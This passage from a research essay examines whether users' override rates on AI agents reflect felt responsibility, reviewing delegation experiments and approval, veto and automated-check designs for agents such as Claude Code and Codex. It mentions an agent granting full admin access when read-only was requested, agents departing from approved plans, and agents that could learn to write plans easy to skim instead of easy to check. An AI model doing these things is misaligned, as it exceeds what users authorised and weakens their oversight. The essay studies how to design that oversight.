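| Fast filter alone | 93.4% | 8.5% |
| Filter and second look | 83% | 0.4% |

Suppose that 1 per cent of actions are dangerous. The filter alone would have an override rate of 9.3 per cent, and the full check 1.2 per cent. The rate falls by almost nine-tenths because nearly everything the filter stops is acceptable, and the full check still stops most of the dangerous actions. When unwanted actions are rare, an override rate mostly reflects *f*. Here it falls without any loss of felt responsibility, since a program does the checking.

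The human testers might have felt less responsible as their sessions went on, or they might just have been tired. Nobody asked them, and Anthropic's approval and detection figures don't measure how responsible a person feels.

### "Looks fine to me"

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people miss errors. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an obvious defect for another, and code with a silent defect for the third. Code with an obvious defect failed an automatic check, while code with a silent defect passed it but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

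The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as running tests or asking the agent questions. Effective oversight, which is close to *h*, is whether they found and fixed the defect.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the provided example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The table shows what happened to the 71 silent defects with usable results at each stage of checking.

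| Stage | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Code handed to participants | 71 |
| They did some checking of their own | 65 |
| They checked a risk that mattered for the task | 40 |
| Their check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| They recognised the defect | 30 |
| They fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39 per cent. Most of the defects that went unfixed were never recognised. People recognised 42 per cent of the defects through these stages and fixed 87 per cent of those they recognised. The share of recognised defects that people act on might be even higher with an approval prompt, where the user only has to refuse the code, not repair it.

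Participants did at least some checking of their own for 65 of the 71 defects, so a log would show active and apparently careful users. Their confidence ratings were no more informative, since after 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only for comparing one person's checks with each other. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough with the one they caught.

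Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Success varied even more by defect, from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. The same people can therefore look careless or vigilant in a seeded error test, depending on which errors the researchers plant.

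Taking such a test can also change how people behave. After participants saw their first-round results, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. One said the results had made them suspect a trap. A company that planted errors regularly and told users what they had missed might raise *h* for a while, but it would then be measuring how people behave when they expect a test. Participants also fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. This suggests extra vigilance fades quickly, but those eleven cases came from only six people.

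Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Dissanayake and colleagues think a final approval isn't enough to make users actually responsible for work they can't judge. The study asked participants about their confidence, thoroughness and workload but did not have them rate how responsible they felt. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to be worth much effort. A person could say this and still accept the blame for a defect.

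Yan's study of everyday assistants was also a seeded error test, although approving one of the planted extra actions wasn't always a mistake. People who decided on every action refused 60 per cent of the seven extra actions among the 18. Those refusals alone put their override rate at at least 23 per cent (7 ÷ 18 × 0.6), nearly eight times the refusal rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. They stopped a larger share of the planted actions than Anthropic's testers did, but Yan had also given them far more to refuse.

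### Approving more and interrupting more

A user can also override an agent while it is working. Anthropic's February 2026 report on agent autonomy found that as Claude Code users gain experience, they interrupt the agent more often but are less likely to approve each step. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

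Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the company mentions other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more of their input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect people adjusting the settings to their taste. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up after ten.

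Anthropic measured the share of turns that users interrupted, which could also explain some of the rise. Suppose a user has a 0.5 per cent chance of interrupting at each action. She would interrupt about 5 per cent of turns with ten actions (1 − 0.995¹⁰) and about 9 per cent of turns with 19 actions. So if experienced users let the agent take more actions per turn, they would interrupt a larger share of turns even if they were no more likely to interrupt at each action.

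People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to a bad action. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19 per cent, users had enough help to carry on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. If a tenant stops her assistant halfway through an email because she would rather finish it herself, she has overridden it but may have no complaint about what it wrote.

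Between August and December 2025, the average number of times people at Anthropic stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have stepped in less because there was less to correct, even if they felt as responsible as before.

If the tenant stops approving every email and instead watches her assistant work and interrupts it, a company that counts refused prompts will record no overrides, while one that counts interruptions will record more than before. She may feel just as responsible for her emails as before.

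## Which behaviour shows that people feel less responsible?

Researchers also connect responsibility with behaviours other than overriding. People cheat through machines, keep more money when a machine is involved, and hand over choices they would rather not make. They might do any of these because they feel less responsible, but they might also have other reasons.

### Die rolls reported by a machine

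In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Everyone saw the same ten rolls on a screen. Reporting all ten honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways. The percentages are rounded and were nearly the same in two experiments, with 597 and 801 people.

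| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Chose a number to report for each face of the die | 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Picked honest, partly inflated or all-six training data | 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

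In the first experiment, people had to use the method they were given. In the second, people given a program could still report the rolls themselves, and about half did. The table counts only those who used the program, but they were no more dishonest than people who had no choice.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan compares the machine to a buffer that lowers a person's own moral accountability. But the researchers inferred this from the cheating. They also asked people at the end how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear interpretation of the answers.

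The participants also set the program up once, saw its reports only afterwards and couldn't stop any of them. Suppose the tenant tells her assistant, "Get me out of the lease as cheaply as possible", and it emails the landlord a false claim that the flat is damp. The die-roll results suggest that people give such instructions more readily than they would tell the lie themselves. The results don't show whether she would let the email through if she read it first.

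### Other reasons to turn the dial

The 15 per cent is less dramatic than it looks, because only one of the seven notches counted as honest and people who set the dial at random would have picked it about 14 per cent of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the size of the reported rolls instead, so the scoring can't explain the whole result. But someone who turned the dial by one notch counted as a partial cheat, perhaps without knowing what that notch would do.

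Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. All 788 participants used the dial, and half of them could preview what the program would report at each setting. The preview made no reliable difference to the settings people chose, which averaged 4.28 with it and 4.09 without it on a scale from 1 (honest) to 7 (all sixes). Participants who had the preview did use it, since they tried more than twice as many settings as the others and predicted their earnings more accurately. Not knowing what the program would do is therefore a poor excuse for most of the cheating.

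The labels mattered much more. The average setting was 3.56 when the ends of the dial read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", compared with 4.80 for "accuracy" and "profit". People also considered a high setting more permissible with the neutral labels. Some of Köbis's participants may have thought that a study offering them a "maximize profit" setting allowed them to use it, and people can feel fully responsible for a choice they think is allowed.

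Participants reported little guilt with either pair of labels, and their ratings did not differ between the pairs, even though the labels changed how much people cheated. Guilt may still have influenced their choices, because people who would have felt guilty about cheating could choose the honest setting and then truthfully report no guilt. A question asked after the choice can't detect this. Engelmann and colleagues also asked about responsibility, but their paper discusses only the answers about guilt.

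It is also unclear how much of the cheating depends on the delegate being a machine. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no reliable difference between those for the human and those for the machine. In a tax game, people intended the machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and the human 85 per cent, a small but reliable difference.

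Rahwan points out that even with a complete log, we can't be sure what a user intended. The log would look the same whether a user who wrote "Maximize my profit" had an innocent goal or was covertly asking the AI to cheat.

### Keeping more money

In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money between herself and a stranger, who has to accept the result. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) gave people $10 to divide and let them have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35 per cent used ChatGPT, although it took them much longer, and these people gave the recipient significantly less.

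Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people were offloading responsibility. To check that social distance alone didn't explain the result, they used a control in which an ordinary program followed the same procedure. But people chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those who already meant to keep more money might have been more willing to involve it. Generally generous people were more likely to involve it, so the result isn't simply due to selfish people choosing AI. Generous people who wanted to keep the money this time may still have been drawn to ChatGPT.

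The study measured how much responsibility people attributed to the AI. Those who attributed more were more likely to involve it, but they may still have felt fully responsible themselves.

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), an older experiment, measured perceived responsibility more directly. People made a joint decision in a modified dictator game with either a human or a machine, and the type of partner had no effect on perceived responsibility or guilt. Sharing a decision could still dilute responsibility if human and machine partners dilute it equally.

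Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied how much influence each person's choices had on the training of an algorithm. People chose more selfishly when they had less influence. Because the researchers set each person's influence, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between people who chose to delegate and people who didn't. But a person with less influence over an outcome is less responsible for it, so her choices needn't reflect a mistaken feeling about her responsibility.

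Another approach is to measure how much people would pay to avoid responsibility. *Estimating peoples' dilution of responsibility through delegation* describes a registered experiment in which dictators can pay to make a selfish division more likely, either by deciding themselves or by delegating to a randomly chosen person. Suppose someone would pay 20 cents for this when she decides herself and 35 cents when somebody else does. The selfish division is worth the same to her either way, so the extra 15 cents could be what she would pay to avoid choosing it herself. This controls for greed better than counting selfish choices does. But she might also pay to avoid looking selfish, so the researchers would still have to ask her how responsible she felt.

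### Handing over a hard choice

People can also delegate a choice from which they have nothing to gain. In two experiments, Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked 5,639 people to choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A for seven children. The experimenters made the donation for one in ten participants, except in a version where the choice was hypothetical. Depending on their group, people could let an AI or another participant choose for them, and would then never learn the result.

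In the first experiment, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and about 7 per cent to the other participant. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28 and 18 per cent. Hüholt and Szech think people delegated partly to shift responsibility.

The reasons people gave in the first experiment tell a different story. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of people:

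| Reason for delegating | To the AI (68 people) | To a person (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It would make a better decision | 30 | 1 |
| To hand over responsibility | 13 | 12 |

About as many people wanted to hand over responsibility to the AI as to a person. The AI was more popular largely because some people thought it would choose better.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that this belief may be an excuse. In the second experiment, people who could delegate to the AI rated its moral capability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person rated it 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these versions at random, so having a real decision to delegate probably improved their opinion of the AI. But the difference is small, and they may also have thought harder about the AI's abilities because the answer mattered.

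This study did ask people how responsible they felt, but its score combined felt responsibility with moral obligation and how responsible people wanted to be. On this five-point scale, people who delegated scored about 0.76 points lower, and the drop was 0.24 points larger when they delegated to an AI than to a person. For felt responsibility alone, the extra drop with an AI was 0.19 points.

Most of this extra drop comes from people who kept the decision. They scored 0.16 points higher when the alternative was an AI than when it was a person, while those who delegated to the AI scored only about 0.08 points lower than those who delegated to a person. People also chose whether to delegate, and those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to do it. Someone who delegates without learning what the delegate chose has also given up real control, so a lower rating could be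 accurate.

People can also blame a machine to soften other people's reactions. Hüholt and Szech cite earlier work in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if she had delegated the task to a machine. A tenant who knows this could blame her AI assistant for a rude email to escape her landlord's anger, and still feel that the email was her fault.

### When delegation makes people more generous

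Delegating should make people less generous if it makes them feel less responsible and feeling less responsible makes them selfish. The evidence is mixed. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, describes first results from a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, designed for 3,200 people. Participants made decisions themselves or through an AI, which they controlled by setting its rules, goals, training data or prompt.

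Delegating made people more generous in the dictator game. It made them less cooperative in the other three games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, though both would earn more if both cooperated.
- In the stag hunt, cooperation pays only if the other player cooperates too.
- In the snowdrift game, each player would rather leave the work to the other, but doing it alone is better than leaving it undone.

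The dictator game is the best test of the four because the recipient can't do anything in return. In the other games, people may refuse to cooperate because they expect their partner to refuse, however responsible they feel. Yet the dictator game is the one game where delegation made people kinder. This may be because people setting a rule in advance think about what would be fair in general, while people deciding on the spot think about the money in front of them.

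People were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing the game themselves. Money therefore explains at least part of their behaviour. RC Trust's summary mentions no measure of felt responsibility, so any conclusion about how responsible people felt would be an inference.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports another good effect of delegation, in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Tontrup and Sprigman found the reverse in their dictator game, but their participants chose whether to involve the AI and used it to deliver a decision about money. Whether delegation makes people more selfish seems to depend on the game, how they instruct the machine and whether they chose to use it. Selfish behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence about how responsible people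 feel.

### Does being accountable make people check more?

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction by making people more accountable and observing how they supervise a machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), in which people worked with an automated aid. Participants who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying too much on the aid, such as missing a problem it didn't report or following its advice against better evidence.

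Accountability can therefore improve supervision without making people feel responsible. The tenant might read her emails more carefully because she dreads an awkward conversation with her landlord, and still think of them as the assistant's work.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied responsibility and reliance. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The researchers set the AI to be wrong half of the time. About half of the participants also saw an explanation of which features of the car had led to the AI's answer.

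People who held the AI more responsible for the results were more likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, even after accounting for how competent they thought the AI was. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can backfire, because people who find an AI transparent hold it more responsible and so check it less.

This is hard to establish because participants rated responsibility after all twelve tasks, so those who had often deferred to the AI could reasonably say that it was responsible for the results. One question even explained "responsibility" as "contribution", and none asked participants how responsible they felt.

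The researchers varied only whether people saw explanations, and the effects were weak. Seeing explanations correlated at 0.10 with holding the AI responsible and at 0.105 with switching to a wrong answer. With 200 people, a correlation below about 0.14 could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that explanations made people hold the AI more responsible or switch to wrong answers more often, though the pattern is worth testing.

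Matschak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, reminding users that the final decision is theirs or making them justify a change of mind. A study testing either idea would be closer to Skitka's, because it would change people's accountability instead of asking them afterwards about the AI's responsibility.

### Repair, disclosure and apology

People's behaviour after a mistake may show more about how responsible they feel than their behaviour before it, because they then have someone to answer to. Suppose the assistant ends the lease by mistake and the tenant's lodger loses his room. The tenant could help him find another, tell him how it happened, or apologise. Each of these is closer to answering for an outcome than pressing "stop" is, but people can do each for other reasons.

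Repairing the harm is often in the user's own interest. The tenant would ring the landlord to get her flat back whoever was at fault. She gains less from spending an evening looking for a room for the lodger, so doing that is better evidence that she feels responsible, though she may just be kind. A researcher would need to know how much an uninvolved person would help the same lodger, and count only what the tenant does beyond that.

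Disclosure is harder to interpret. "My assistant sent it" could be an excuse or an honest account of what went wrong, and a tenant who doesn't mention the assistant could be taking the blame or hiding her carelessness. It is similarly unclear why the postcard writers didn't credit the AI. The rest of the message helps, because a tenant who adds "and I should have checked" is accepting responsibility, while one who adds "so please contact the company" is passing it on.

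Apologising takes little effort, and people often do it out of politeness. An assistant could also write the apology for the user. An apology is better evidence that she feels responsible if she writes it herself, names what she did wrong and offers to put it right. But someone who feels responsible may be too ashamed to write, so silence doesn't show that she feels no responsibility.

These measures work only when something has gone wrong. A careful user who catches every bad email has nothing to repair, so comparing how often users apologise would make the careful ones look less responsible.

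### An experiment to test the override rate

To test whether the override rate can measure felt responsibility, researchers would have to change how responsible people feel while keeping the assistant's proposals the same. The following experiment could do that.

Each participant supervises an assistant that sends 100 short messages about payments to other participants. Ten contain a planted error that costs the recipient a dollar. The supervisor's pay is fixed, so she has no financial reason to care about the errors. Beforehand, a separate group confirms that people recognise the errors when they look for them and don't object to the other 90 messages.

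The researchers randomly assign people to approval, a veto window, or act and report. Within each arrangement, half learn that they will have to explain their decisions to a recipient afterwards, and the other half learn that nobody will ask them to.

Stopping a message has to take the same effort in every group, say one click and ten seconds, and work equally well. Recipients read their messages only after the session, so that reversing a sent message is as effective as refusing a draft. Everyone presses "next" after each message, and in the approval group this also sends it. The required click makes the veto window less realistic, because people can't just ignore it, but without it the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference between groups came from the arrangement or from the extra click in the approval group.

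Participants answer a question about responsibility twice before anyone knows the outcome. The question is how far the participant would feel she owed the recipient an explanation if a message caused trouble. She answers once after a few practice messages and again after the last real one. Because her first answer comes before the real messages, it can't be an excuse for what she did with them. Since the question might itself make people more careful, some participants are asked only the second time.

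The program records whether people open the details of a message, how long they look, and which messages they stop. At the end, everyone learns of the same problem, which nobody could have caught, and can give up part of their pay to compensate the recipient. If the problem depended on how well people supervised, careful supervisors would have less to repair. Another group that supervised nothing gets the same offer, which shows how much people give out of kindness.

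Suppose that without the accountability instruction, people rate their responsibility at 40 out of 100 and stop four bad messages and one good one, an override rate of 5 per cent. The table shows four possible results of adding the instruction.

| Felt responsibility | Bad messages stopped | Good messages stopped | Override rate | Verdict on the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 9% | Supports it |
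| 60 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 9% | Supports it, but people are only more cautious |
| 60 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 5% | Counts against it: they feel more responsible and override no more |
| 40 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 9% | Counts against it: they override more and feel no more responsible |

The last row is the expected result if people check carefully only because they fear the conversation. If the instruction changes neither the feeling nor the rate, the experiment has not tested the measure, and the researchers need a stronger instruction.

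The instruction could raise felt responsibility and the override rate separately, so a change in both averages isn't enough to link them. Within each group, people who felt more responsible at the start should also stop more messages. Checking and later repair should increase too. If people who override more don't give up more of their pay, the override rate may reflect attention to the task rather than a sense of having to answer for it.

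Comparing the three arrangements is another way to test whether the rate at which people stop messages reflects how responsible they feel. If people under act and report stopped half as many messages as people under approval but felt just as responsible, a company couldn't use the rate to show that switching arrangements had made its users feel less responsible. The rate might still be useful for comparing users of the same arrangement.

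The researchers should also make the errors harder to spot for some participants. Those participants will almost certainly stop fewer errors, as programmers did with the less obvious defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. If they feel as responsible as everyone else, the experiment could show at most that the rate at which people stop errors rises and falls with felt responsibility when everything else stays the same.

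The experiment would need about 175 people in each group, or 1,050 across the six main groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between people with and without the instruction. Showing that the instruction works better in one arrangement than in another would take several times as many people.

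## When should an AI assistant ask, and when should it act and report?

A designer can have three reasons for making an assistant ask before it acts. Asking may prevent an error, such as a wrong date. It may keep the assistant within what the user has authorised. It may also help the user remain the author of what happens, by leaving the user something to decide. The same prompt often has to serve all three purposes, although the three reasons call for questions in different cases.

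| What the assistant is about to do | Preventing errors | Respecting her authority | Keeping her the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the landlord the notice she dictated | Ask, because the date may be wrong | No need to ask | No need to ask |
| Accept a lower rent, which she would almost certainly want | No need to ask | Ask | Ask |
| Write the birthday message to her mother that she requested | No need to ask | No need to ask | Ask what she wants to say |

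The aims can also conflict. Questions about the birthday message may leave the tenant with less attention for checking the date in the notice. If she taps "always allow" for emails to her landlord, she authorises them all at once but loses the chance to spot a mistake before each one is sent. A second program that checks every email could prevent errors without her ever knowing what the assistant sent.

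### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how a program can choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Horvitz's program, LookOut, read the email a user had open and estimated the probability *p* that she wanted to schedule something. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

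Each option has one value if she wants the action and another if she doesn't. The program multiplies the first by *p* and the second by 1 − *p*, adds them, and picks the option with the highest total. Here are some made-up values for the email that ends the lease, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | She wants it sent | She doesn't want it sent |
|---|---|---|
| Send it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.95 | 0.9 |
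| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Sending is then worth *p*, asking is worth 0.9 + 0.05*p*, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.6*p*. The assistant should do nothing if *p* is below about 15 per cent, send the email if *p* is above about 95 per cent, and ask in between. If the assistant were only opening her calendar, she could close it with a click, so an unwanted action might be worth 0.8 instead of 0. With the other values unchanged, the assistant should then act without asking if *p* is above about 67 per cent.

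The values also depend on the moment. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and doing nothing is worse when she is in a hurry. LookOut let users set the two thresholds themselves. If it asked and nobody answered, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, whereas an assistant using a veto window would go ahead. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure, such as by showing a whole week when it couldn't work out the day. Similarly, an assistant that isn't sure whether the tenant wants to leave could save a draft without sending it.

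This all depends on a good estimate of *p*. An assistant working from the outdated job offer in the tenant's calendar might estimate *p* at 98 per cent and send the email.

### What is a careless answer worth?

Horvitz's model assigns a single value to asking about an action the user doesn't want, so it doesn't separate the annoyance of being asked from the risk that the user says yes without looking. The following rule, which does not appear in any of the sources cited here, adds that risk to his model.

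Suppose the assistant will act unless the user refuses. As in the formula for the override rate, *b* is the share of actions she would object to and *h* is the share of those she stops. *L* is the loss from an unwanted action, and *c* is the cost of asking. On average, a question saves her *b* × *h* × *L*, so asking pays when

*b* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 1 per cent of an assistant's actions are unwanted, each takes the user 60 minutes to put right, and a question takes her 12 seconds, or 0.2 minutes. If she stops 90 per cent of unwanted actions when asked, each question saves 0.54 minutes on average, which is more than it takes. If she stops only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did with a dangerous command, each question saves 0.08 minutes, which is less than it takes. She would have to stop more than a third of unwanted actions for the questions to save time overall.

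An assistant should still sometimes ask a careless user. Even at 13.6 per cent, asking is worthwhile if the loss would be more than about two and a half hours. Losing a flat is far worse than that, so the assistant should ask about the lease even if the user will probably tap "yes" without reading.

The rule treats each question separately, but people may read less carefully as they get more questions. Suppose the assistant takes 100 actions a day, ten of them serious. The tenant loses 600 minutes if a serious action is unwanted, and six minutes if any other action is. If the assistant asks about all 100 and she stops 13.6 per cent of the unwanted ones, she saves about 9 minutes a day and spends 20 answering. If it asks only about the ten serious ones and she reads carefully enough to stop 90 per cent of the unwanted ones, she saves 54 minutes and spends two. Even if she still stops only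 13.6 per cent, she saves about 8 minutes and spends two. This assumes the assistant can tell which ten are serious.

The rule doesn't account for the downside of refusing an action she would have liked. It also covers only the first aim, preventing errors. Accepting a lower rent on her behalf might cost her nothing, but it still isn't the assistant's decision.

### What developers do now

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes three safeguards for an agent that worked in a web browser. The agent asked before it completed an action with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email. When it was logged into a sensitive site, such as a bank account, a "watch mode" paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. It was also supposed to refuse some tasks, such as gambling or transferring money between accounts.

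In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked in 91 per cent of the cases where it should have, which the company considers an underestimate. For payments, important messages and changes to who can access a document, it asked at least 99.9 per cent of the time. It refused 89 per cent of the high-stakes financial tasks. These figures measure how reliably the agent asked or refused, not whether anyone would have read the question. Similarly, watch mode can check that a user is present but not that she is paying attention.

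OpenAI has since withdrawn this product. Its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs people to two successors, ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser. The page still advises against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", which is about as vague as "take care of the move".

Coding agents have moved away from asking before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that constant prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an automated check as an alternative to these prompts. On 14 August, it made the check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had set a different default. On 22 October, it announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

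The check is a separate program that looks for destructive or irreversible actions and for actions aimed outside the user's own working environment. If it blocks one, Claude usually tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking about each action. The check should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To do those, the user has to leave this mode or run the command herself.

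OpenAI offers something similar for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent, instead of the user, approves or denies actions that would take Codex outside its restricted workspace. In this mode, if the second agent denies an action, Codex must find a much safer way or stop and ask.

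Both companies still use prompts in some cases. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes three options for people who use Claude in a web browser: approving each action, leaving the decision to the automated check, or having no check. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* adds that Claude needs approval for every action on some websites. Even so, most actions in these products now happen under something close to act and report, and the user gets a question only when a program finds a reason for one.

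### What people say they want

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. The survey covered 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person rated one scenario from each area. People wanted the AI to do "a lot" or all of the task in 41 per cent of the ratings, and none of it in 16 per cent.

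| Area | Average wish for automation (0 = none, 4 = all) | Wanted the AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10% |

People who trusted the AI more with a task wanted it to do more, by about half a point on the scale in the table for each point of trust on a five-point scale. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it, but that link was about a sixth as strong. Concern about privacy had no reliable link to how much people wanted the AI to do once the researchers accounted for the other answers. Since people answered all these questions together, the survey can't show whether trusting an AI makes people want to delegate a task, or whether wanting to be rid of a task makes them say they trust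 an AI with it.

Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should work. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. One respondent wanted the AI to find appointment times but get approval before confirming any. Yet only 9 per cent of the 2,156 usable descriptions explicitly mentioned approving, reviewing or otherwise controlling what the AI did. Many people may have taken such control for granted, so the share who want it could be much higher, but the descriptions are weak evidence that most people want a final say.

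The scenarios were also hypothetical, and 88 per cent of respondents considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. People may feel differently about delegating an email once an agent has sent one they never saw, as the students with delegation regret did. The survey is therefore a poor guide to when people would want to be asked, though it is a good guide to which tasks they would hand over.

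### Would fewer prompts make people more careful?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers should treat a user's attention as scarce and save it for decisions that need human judgement. People who must approve many routine steps stop checking what they approve. The prompts then protect nobody, but they still leave a record of the user's approval, which others can use to blame her.

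Anthropic's test supports replacing at least some prompts with an automated check. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it let through. If both had reviewed every command, the testers would therefore have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point. In the rule for when to ask, a check this good would cut the share of unwanted actions that reach the user from 1 per cent to 0.11 per cent. Asking even a careful user would then save only 0.06 minutes, less than the 0.2 minutes it takes to ask.

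But those commands were clearly dangerous, the kind the check is meant to catch. An email that ends a lease looks ordinary, and only the tenant knows whether she still wants to leave. When Anthropic introduced the check, it warned that the check may let risky actions through if the user's intention is ambiguous or if it has too little information about the user's situation. The check did catch a mismatch inside the company, when someone asked for read-only access to billing and Claude tried to grant full administrative control, but that request was specific enough to compare with the action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

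It is also unclear whether people look harder at the prompts that remain. Mitchell and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt it, drawn from a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge. As a machine does more, the people supervising it lose practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are least able to step in when they are needed. A tenant who gets one question a month may have forgotten what the assistant is working on. In Yan's experiment, people who had set rules in advance were, if anything, less strict about the requests that still reached them.

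Removing prompts may also leave people responsible for results they never considered. Suppose the assistant handles the tenant's move for a month without asking her anything, and every step is sensible. She now has a new flat, a moving date and a broadband contract, all in her name. An automated check would have found nothing wrong, but she has to live with these choices and couldn't tell a friend why she picked that flat.

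This objection applies to decisions that shape the result and that the user would want to make herself. For these, an assistant should ask even if it would almost certainly guess right. The objection doesn't justify a prompt for every command, though. Someone who approves forty file changes by habit hasn't considered them, and a programmer may not care about being the author of each one.

Mitchell and colleagues propose making some prompts more demanding. The user might have to write down her own view before she sees the assistant's, or give her reasons for approving. Their position paper doesn't test these ideas on AI agents, and they note early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. The extra effort raises *c*, so it makes sense only where *L* is large or where the decision matters to the user for its own sake.

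They also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to skim instead of easy to check. This is a prediction, but it gives developers another reason not to treat approvals as proof that people agreed.

### Plans, previews, undo and reports

Approving a plan probably contributes most to the user's sense of authorship, because she can change what will happen before the assistant has settled the details. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from research on writers, whose sense of ownership seems to depend mainly on planning. A plan also shows the user what she is authorising, and Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans. Plan approval is less reliable as protection against errors. In the study by He and colleagues, plausible but wrong plans could mislead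 people, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, though it can depart from it.

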